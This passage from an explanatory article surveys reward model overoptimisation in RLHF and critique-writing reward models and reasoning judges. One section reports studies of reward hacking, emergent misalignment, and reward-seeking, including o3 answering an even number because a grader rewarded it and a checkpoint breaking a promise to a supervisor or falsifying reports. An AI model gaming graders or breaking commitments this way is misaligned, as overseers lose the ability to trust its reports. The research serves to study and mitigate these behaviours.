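| B | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| E | 2 | +7 | 9 |

With best-of-n selection, the user receives E whenever it is among the n samples, and otherwise usually B. A small sample rarely contains E, but a large one usually does:

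| Samples, n | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks early and then falls below its starting point. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if the KL penalty is weak. The formula for the ideal policy makes E about one-ninth as likely as B when β is 1, but about 890 times as likely when β is 0.1.

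The decline in the example depends on the worst answer having the largest error. If errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, but by less than their scores indicated. With equal spread in quality and error, an answer that scored 4 points above average would on average be 2 points better than average. For quality to fall, the optimiser has to reach answers for which a higher score no longer predicts higher quality. This can happen if, say, the policy starts to write answers longer than any in the training data.

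### The founding experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall in real language models. Tracking true quality through many training runs would have taken a huge number of human labels, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold judge, a trusted evaluator that stands in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold judge.

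They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. Two curves fitted the gold scores, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here the coefficient a determines the early gains, and b determines how quickly they erode. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and is back to its starting value of 0 at d = 4.

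For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert these distances into numbers of samples. The peak at d = 2 corresponds to a KL of 4, or choosing the best of about 147 answers. Reaching d = 3 takes about 22,000 answers, and d = 4 takes about 24 million. Few developers would sample that many, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than selection does, because each update builds on the previous ones.

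Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality declined later. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

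The distance d is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to achieve the same gain, partly because it changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

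Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a small reward model and the gold judge that supplied its labels. In real training the labels can be wrong too, as when people approve a convincing wrong answer, and the gold-judge design leaves out this error. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

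### How much optimisation the data can support

Although more comparisons helped, Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If developers have M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

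The argument treats the true quality of a policy's answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and picking it costs a KL of about log n. More generally, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than σ√(2K) from a KL budget of K. The data sets a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so even someone who knew the best answer in the data could gain only about σ√(2 log 2M). The smaller limit applies. (The full theorem also multiplies M by the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.)

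Once the KL divergence K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the policy is moving further than the data can support. Extra data raises this limit slowly, since ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of KL. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the judge. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n selection at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each reward model. They repeated some tests with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. They also tried reweighting the sampled answers by the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy.

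A linear function of √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because a linear function of log M fitted the smallest reward model about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger models with clean labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M.

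Gao and colleagues' curves show what happens as optimisation against one reward model increases, including the decline. Aouad and colleagues' law gives the height of the peak for a given amount of data but does not cover the drop beyond it. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues assume an ideal reward model whose score is the expected quality given the data. Optimising harder against such a model never lowers expected quality, so the curve flattens instead of turning down. With real reward models, quality falls because they give confident scores to answers unlike anything in their data. The tests also used no human labels or reinforcement learning, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning can produce answers that would never turn up in 8,192 samples from its starting point.

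### KL penalties

The usual defence is the KL penalty, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty helps only a developer who knows roughly where the gold score peaks, and the reward model's own score does not show that.

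A KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward model's errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The policy can then produce answers with enormous errors so rarely that the KL divergence barely increases, and still raise its average score by any amount.

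Suppose a policy gives an answer with an error of at least 1,000 in 1% of cases, or one with an error of at least a million in 0.001% of cases. Either change raises the average score by at least 10. The KL cost depends on how rare such answers were to begin with:

| Smallest error, t | Share of answers | KL if the original probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
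| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the same gain in score always requires about 10 units of KL. With the heavy tail, the required KL shrinks towards zero as the errors become larger and rarer. Nearly all the answers stay the same, so average quality doesn't change while the reward rises.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. A 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that this model overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about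 13, though a stronger search might find sequences that raise it more.

But Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because the features that make a reward model overrate an answer also tend to make it bad, as with answer E above. In that case, a KL penalty gives no guarantee, even if no error is extreme.

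Heavy-tailed errors are easier to deal with, because a bounded reward, such as a score from 1 to 10, rules them out. GRPO has a similar effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation limits any answer's advantage to √(G − 1) in a group of G answers, or about 7.9 in a group of 64. Bounding the reward does not fix moderate errors associated with low quality, and it can introduce new errors where the real stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

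### Ensembles

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

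Suppose three reward models give a good answer scores of 8, 8 and 7, and a bad one 10, 10 and 5. The bad answer has the higher average, 8.3 against 7.7, but ranking by the lowest score favors the good answer, 7 against 5. If all three models had given the bad answer a 9, no rule for combining their scores would have favored the good answer.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 samples, the lowest-score and disagreement rules showed no overoptimisation. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score and disagreement rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to avoid it, and the policy then learned noticeably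 less.

These results cover 3,000 steps of PPO on a small policy, and longer training might still find answers that all five models score too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion the same year, stating in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Some reward hacking is likely to remain because a preference for length or agreement that comes from the shared data will appear in every member of the ensemble, even though different seeds produce different accidental errors.

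### Fresh labels

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a and b stay the same and the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score is b × d × log k higher than after a single run. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, one run to d = 10 raises the score by 4.2, while four rounds of 2.5 raise it by 7.7.

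Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. The benefit of repeating RLHF therefore ran out sooner than a formula with fixed coefficients would suggest.

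Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original supervised version each round was the safest choice, though it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

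New labels cost money every round, and they fix only the errors that labellers can see. Human labellers can also be wrong, unlike the gold judge in this experiment, which was right by definition.

### Effects beyond the trained task

The experiments so far measure the quality of answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, but rewarding exploits may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may happen because a policy that learns one exploit also learns, more generally, that satisfying the evaluator is separate from doing the task.

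It is not yet clear how strong the effect is in other settings. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied it at the UK AI Security Institute, outside Anthropic's systems, and got a partial result. A reader commenting on their post pointed out that misalignment was rare on all but one of the tests and that the error bars were fairly wide. The reader also noted a conflict with Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that it does not learn to hack against instructions. In the UK study, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the most misalignment on average.

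*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies a related tendency. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model can hack by habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives an example from the training of OpenAI's o3. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

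Beliefs are hard to test through the prompt, because a model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards one coding style while the company's leadership prefers another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies use the style they learned the grader rewards, the grader's supposed preference is driving their behaviour. The researchers included the leadership's opposing preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and adopt the style for their sake.

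The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that had included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as reinforcement learning went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late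 checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any invented documents, so the main effect was that the model became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Training on reward hacking also increased reward-seeking. A version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly than the gpt-oss version, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. The method is not perfectly calibrated. The researchers trained one model to please users above all, and on three of four tests it still appeared to favour the grader slightly.

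The grader in these experiments is a program that checks code, so exact checks do not prevent reward-seeking. A more accurate reward model might not remove it either, because a reward-seeking policy and one that follows its developers' intentions give the same answers, and receive the same reward, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers train against a particular bad behaviour, the policy may learn only that this grader penalises it.

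## How does writing a critique first change the score?

KL penalties, ensembles and fresh labels all leave the reward model's basic procedure alone. A scalar model computes its score, r(x, y), without writing anything. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, changed the procedure itself. Their model first samples a critique c, given the prompt and the answer, and then computes the score from all three:

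c ∼ p(c | x, y)

score = r(x, y, c)

The symbol ∼ means the model draws c at random from its distribution over possible critiques. A second critique of the same answer can therefore lead to a different score, which does not happen with r(x, y).

### One wrong answer, scored both ways

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school arithmetic. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. How much does he save? The answer to be scored is $42, based on $8 (80% of $10) for Hulu and Disney Plus together and $10 for Netflix, a total of $18. But the $10 price was for each service, so the discounted pair costs $16, and Tim spends $26 and saves $34.

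A scalar verifier, a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, gave this answer a score of 0.999. A generative verifier wrote a critique first. It checked the solution step by step, recalculated the price of the pair as $16, marked that step incorrect and concluded that the answer was wrong. Its score, averaged over many sampled critiques, was 0.0015.

Another of their examples is less clear-cut. A solution to a problem about a straight line contains an algebra mistake and gets an intercept of −23/2 instead of −13. The solution scored 0.827 with the scalar verifier and 0.438 with the generative one. Zhang and colleagues normally averaged the scores from 32 critiques, so if each critique ended in a near-certain verdict, about 14 of the verdicts were that the wrong answer was correct. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems, while this problem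 came from a set of competition problems.

### What a critique adds

A critique depends only on the prompt, the answer and random sampling, so it adds no new evidence about the answer. A judge with unlimited computation could score the answer just as well without it.

Real judges have limited computation. A scalar model produces its score in a single forward pass, one trip through the network's fixed stack of layers. To reject Tim's answer, it would have to work out the price of the pair and compare it with the solution's figure within that pass. A model that writes a critique makes another pass for every token (a word or piece of a word), and each pass can use the text already written. Once the model has written "$16", it can easily use that figure to check the next step.

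A critique also makes the judge's criteria explicit, which helps only if they are the right ones. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge wrote that the longer list was more comprehensive and could be more helpful. A judge trained on preference pairs wrote that the user had asked for two species, and chose the shorter answer.

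New information has to come from outside the judge, such as from a model with more knowledge, a program that runs the submitted code, or a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues used reference solutions only to prepare the training data, and the finished verifier scores new answers without them. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution when it wrote each training critique, because a model that guesses "Yes" or "No" is right half the time and can reach the right verdict by bad reasoning.

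### Critiques from another model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a separate language model write the critiques. Six language models each critiqued every answer in 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. For each critic, the researchers appended its critiques to the answers and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. The same critic then wrote critiques for the test pairs. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that some of these reward models ranked correctly.

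| Reward model built on | Critic | Chat | Trick questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command R (35B) | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R (35B) | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the LLaMA-7B model's accuracy on reasoning from 54.5% to 75.0%. Critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1% and also reduced accuracy on trick questions and safety. They raised the chat score, but this is weak evidence that they helped, because most of these reward models were far below chance on chat after so little training.

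Command R had already learned from many preferences before Ye and colleagues turned it into a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques improved its score on trick questions but slightly lowered its other three scores. Critiques also helped less when there was more labelled data. A reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base model did about as well with 5,000 pairs and critiques from Command R+, a larger model from the same company, as with 90,000 pairs alone. With 200,000 pairs, Command R+'s critiques made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were better, and training on 5,000 pairs with them beat training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. From this, Ye and colleagues estimate that one strong critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs.

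Ye and colleagues tested whether the reward model was simply repeating the critic's judgments by having the critic, Command R+, score the answers directly from 0 to 10. Command R+ ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first, while the LLaMA-7B reward model with Command R+'s critiques reached 69.9%. They concluded that critiques do more than transfer knowledge. But a pair counted as correct only if the better answer had the higher score, so ties counted as failures. Ties are common on an 11-point scale, so the direct scores probably understate how well the critic could judge the answers.

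In this design, the critic must write a critique for every answer the reward model scores, so a training run the size of InstructGPT's would require 256,000 critiques from the stronger model. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with their reward models.

### Reward models that write their own critiques

Ankner and colleagues built the critic into the reward model. Their Critique-out-Loud model keeps the layer that predicts the next word, which it uses to write the critique, and adds a layer that outputs the score. Training has three stages:

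1. A large model, Llama-3.1-405B, critiques every answer in the preference data, and a smaller Llama-3 model learns to write similar critiques.
2. The smaller model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the large model's.
3. The smaller model learns to score answers with its own critiques in view.

The loss in the last stage is the Bradley–Terry loss with a critique beside each answer, plus a term that preserves the ability to write critiques:

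loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred, c₁) − r(x, rejected, c₂)) + λ × (loss on predicting the critiques' words)

On RewardBench, the critiques raised average accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one with 70 billion. These gains depended on training the scoring layer on each model's own critiques. When Ankner and colleagues used critiques from the larger expert model instead, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, more than its entire gain, and by 3.03 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A scoring layer trained only on expert critiques apparently works poorly with the weaker ones it gets in use.

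The gains were smaller when the reward models had to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt in Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. Llama-3.1-405B judged the answers, and it had also labelled the training pairs and written the original critiques, so the win rates partly measure agreement with that one model, whereas RewardBench's labels come from other sources.

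*MM-RLHF* (2025) applied the same r(x, y, c) design to multimodal models, which also handle inputs other than text. Human annotators wrote the critiques, which turned out to be too brief. Training on them directly brought no significant improvement, so the researchers expanded them and trained on the longer versions.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes Critic-RM for developers who have no stronger model than their own to learn critiques from. A language model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score. The method keeps the critiques whose scores agree with the human preference label, then improves the remaining set by summarising or ranking them. Ordinary reward models use human labels only to fit scores, but Critic-RM also uses them to select the critiques the model learns from. Training starts with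 most of the weight on writing critiques and gradually shifts it to predicting the reward, because a reward model overfits quickly while critique writing benefits from longer training.

Critic-RM improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges. Using its critiques to correct flawed reasoning raised accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 2.5% to 3.2%. Critic-RM's filter checks only that a critique's score agrees with the label, so a critique that reaches the right conclusion for a bad reason can still pass.

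### Verdicts in words

Zhang and colleagues removed the scoring layer. Their verifier reads the problem, the solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that its next word is "Yes". They trained it with ordinary next-word prediction, using "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. They also included correct solutions for it to imitate, which made it a more accurate verifier.

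Without critiques, the generative verifier did about as well as the scalar one or slightly better. Most of the improvement came when it wrote a critique before the verdict. On two word-manipulation tasks, a program wrote the training critiques, so they contained no mistakes, and selecting answers with the resulting verifier worked nearly as well as using a perfect checker.

The headline gains combine the effect of critiques with that of best-of-n selection. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 37.9% to 53.5% on a test of abstract algebra, but 37.9% is the accuracy of a single sampled answer. Choosing the best of 32 answers with the scalar verifier, without critiques, gave 50%, so critiques account for 3.5 points of the rise. On three other mathematics tests, critiques added between 0.5 and 3.1 points.

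Mahan and colleagues applied the idea to general preferences. Their judge reads two answers and names the better one, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model not yet trained as a judge, reasoning raised accuracy from 52.25% to 67.75% on a set of general instructions and from 60.60% to 75.18% on RewardBench. Training on preference pairs removed this advantage on the general instructions. A scalar model and a trained judge that gave only verdicts both reached about 73% to 74% there, and the best reasoning judge reached 73.9%. In their abstract, Mahan and colleagues still report an advantage of 10% to 45% over scalar models on tasks unlike the training data.

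The judge's accuracy also depended on how it was trained to reason. Training it only on its own reasoning that led to correct verdicts left its accuracy at 67.4%, about the same as before. It reached 73.9% with a DPO loss that also used reasoning that led to wrong verdicts, as examples to avoid. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* likewise found almost no benefit from imitating successful reasoning, which raised a judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%.

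In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in newer models. Before training, reasoning clearly helped Qwen3 judges agree with a gold judge, except for the smallest model, which often skipped the reasoning. After training, the gap between reasoning and answer-only judges was much smaller.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

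GRPO needs a number for every answer, and ideally one that can distinguish two answers that are both good. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9. After reading one answer, it gives the score 7 a probability of 0.6 and the score 8 a probability of 0.4. After reading another, it gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1. If we take the most probable score, both answers get 7. Liu and colleagues instead used the expected score,

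sum over scores s of s × P(s)

which is 7.4 for the first answer and 6.9 for the second.

If the judge compares two answers, it gives the probability p that an answer beats a reference answer. Mahan and colleagues point out that turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives a reward:

r(x, y) − r(x, reference) = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.73 becomes a reward of 1, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

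Reasoning causes a problem for all of these conversions. By the time a critique has explained why answer A is better, the verdict "A" is almost a foregone conclusion, and its probability is close to 1 whether A is slightly better or vastly better. Averaging over several critiques restores some of the gradation. Zhang and colleagues' score is

(1/K) × sum over critiques cᵢ of P("Yes" | x, y, cᵢ)

with K usually 32. If every verdict is near-certain, this is roughly the share of critiques that approved the answer. As with ensembles, averaging removes only the errors that differ from one critique to the next. Ankner and colleagues also averaged up to 16 critiques, and found that accuracy rose only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.7 points.

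In August 2026, *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) proposed ranking-based reward construction, which uses the judge's comparisons and ignores its probabilities. In one version, the judge compares the policy's answers to a prompt with each other, and each answer's reward is the number of others it beats. In another, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, and the reward is the number of anchors it beats. A frozen reference policy writes the anchors, so the standard stays the same as the policy changes.

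The table shows the rewards that a reasoning judge might give four answers to the same prompt, and the advantages that GRPO would compute from those rewards. The answers range from A (the best) to D (the worst).

| Answer | Probability of beating one reference | Advantage | Wins in the group | Advantage | Anchors beaten, out of 4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 | 4 | 1.00 |
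| B | 0.998 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.997 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.45 | 3 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.001 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.67 |

With probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but gets almost no reason to prefer A to C. Counting wins separates all four.

In a consistent ranking of four answers, the win counts are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, so they don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. The counts would be the same if A were barely better than B, or if all four answers were equally good and the judge ordered them by noise. Anchors keep more information about distance, since two answers get different scores only if an anchor lies between them. In the example, no anchor lies between B and C, so they get the same score.

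Comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose the judge compares each pair eight times and prefers A to B seven times, B to C six times, and C to A five times. Each answer then has one win by majority vote, so all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. Wang and colleagues look for the ranking that agrees with as many votes as possible. Here that ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 16 of the 24 votes (7 for A over B, 6 for B over C, and 3 for A over C). A then has two wins, B has one, and C has none.

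In the main experiment, a judge with 8 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with verdict probabilities as the reward and 39.4% with anchors. Taking a majority of eight votes for each comparison raised the win rate to 41.3%.

Anchors are supposed to save computation, but they save little or none at the sizes that Wang and colleagues found sufficient. Comparing 8 answers with 8 anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the answers with each other takes only 28. With 16 answers, the anchors take 128 comparisons and the direct method takes 120. Anchors need fewer comparisons when groups are much larger or when a few anchors are enough. The eight votes multiply the count by eight under either method.

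### Judges that reason from written rules

A judge can also use its critique to apply rules that the developer has written down. In deliberative alignment, a safety-training method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, the judge receives a safety specification s and reasons from it before scoring. The judge samples its critique from p(c | x, y, s), and the score becomes r(x, y, s, c). The specification gives the judge rules that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. Without it, the judge would have to infer those rules from labelled examples.

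Suppose a rule permits general facts about the symptoms of a poisoning but forbids advice on doses. A scalar model that has learned to associate the word "poison" with harm may give a low score to an answer that describes the symptoms and declines to give a dose. A judge that is given the rule can check each part of the answer against the rule and approve it. If the developer changes the rule, the judge can use the new text without new labels. The judge can still misread a rule, or have to decide without one if the rules do not cover a case.

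Language models were already judging answers by written principles in 2022, before deliberative alignment, and Mahan and colleagues note that the models recognised harmful answers considerably better when they reasoned first. Liu and colleagues gave their gold judge rules about helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and following instructions precisely. They added a rule against answers designed to win high scores, because policies in their preliminary experiments had tended to produce them.

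### The cost of reasoning

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter judge took 0.12 seconds to give a verdict alone and 27 seconds to give one after reasoning. If it handled one case at a time, the judge would need about 8 hours for 256,000 verdicts without reasoning and 80 days with it. Developers shorten both times by running many cases in parallel, but they have to pay for the hardware. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours.

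Critiques can reduce the number of solutions that need to be generated. On competition mathematics, Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions, or about 5. But with 32 critiques for each solution, the verifier writes about 160 critiques to save about 27 solutions.

Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow model reasons only when it is unsure. It reads two answers and first computes the probabilities of the verdicts "A" and "B" as its next word. Two measures of confidence then decide whether it continues:

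- The gap between the two probabilities. If A has 0.55 and B has 0.40, the gap is 0.15, which suggests a close call.
- How little probability goes to words other than "A" and "B". A model that is sure of its verdict gives the other words almost none.

If both measures fall below their thresholds, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to take as a signal to reason. The thresholds are the average values for training pairs that the model judged correctly. Both modes use the same network, so the model doesn't have to read the answers again. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version, including on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that each have an objectively correct verdict.

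| Benchmark | Verdict only | Always reasoning | Fast-Slow | Tokens saved against always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |

The model loses almost no accuracy and saves 22.5% of the tokens on average. It saves few tokens on hard pairs because it is rarely confident about them. Across the three benchmarks, it still reasons in 61% of cases. Misplaced confidence was rare. Of the 1,523 quick verdicts that reasoning could have corrected, the model skipped reasoning on only 64.

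On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 wrong verdicts but also overturned 127 right ones. A perfect rule for choosing between the two modes would reach 90.3% there, compared with 73.0% for the confidence rule.

The Fast-Slow model only compares pairs, so a developer who wanted to use it with GRPO would have to turn its verdicts into rewards, for instance by counting wins. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same Qwen3 base, needs only one pass per answer and averaged 83.2 on the three benchmarks, close to the Fast-Slow model's 84.3. But Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 pairs for the Fast-Slow model. When the Fast-Slow model gave only verdicts, without reasoning, it averaged 77.6, 5.6 points below Skywork-Reward-V2. Reasoning when unsure added 6.7 points, which put it ahead.

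## How can a reward model be trained to write sound critiques?

Mahan and colleagues found that a judge learns little by imitating its own successful reasoning. In 2025, reinforcement learning became the standard method, with the judge as the policy. The judge reads a preference pair, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. A program compares the verdict with the label and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 or −1 for a mismatch. Training with GRPO or a similar algorithm then reinforces the critique along with the verdict, even though the critique's content has no effect on the reward.

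### Rewarding correct verdicts

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this recipe to train DeepSeek-GRM. The model first writes principles for judging answers to a prompt, then critiques the answers by them and scores each one from 1 to 10. A preliminary test suggested that principles help only if they are good. GPT-4o judged difficult chat pairs no better with principles it had written itself (75.9% accuracy) than without any (76.1%). When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8%.

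The model first learned to imitate principles and critiques that had given the best answer the highest score. Prompts that it always got right were excluded. It then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the best answer had the highest score and −1 otherwise. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 69.9 on four sets of benchmark pairs, or 67.5 without the principles. An ordinary judge built from the same base model averaged 67.8.

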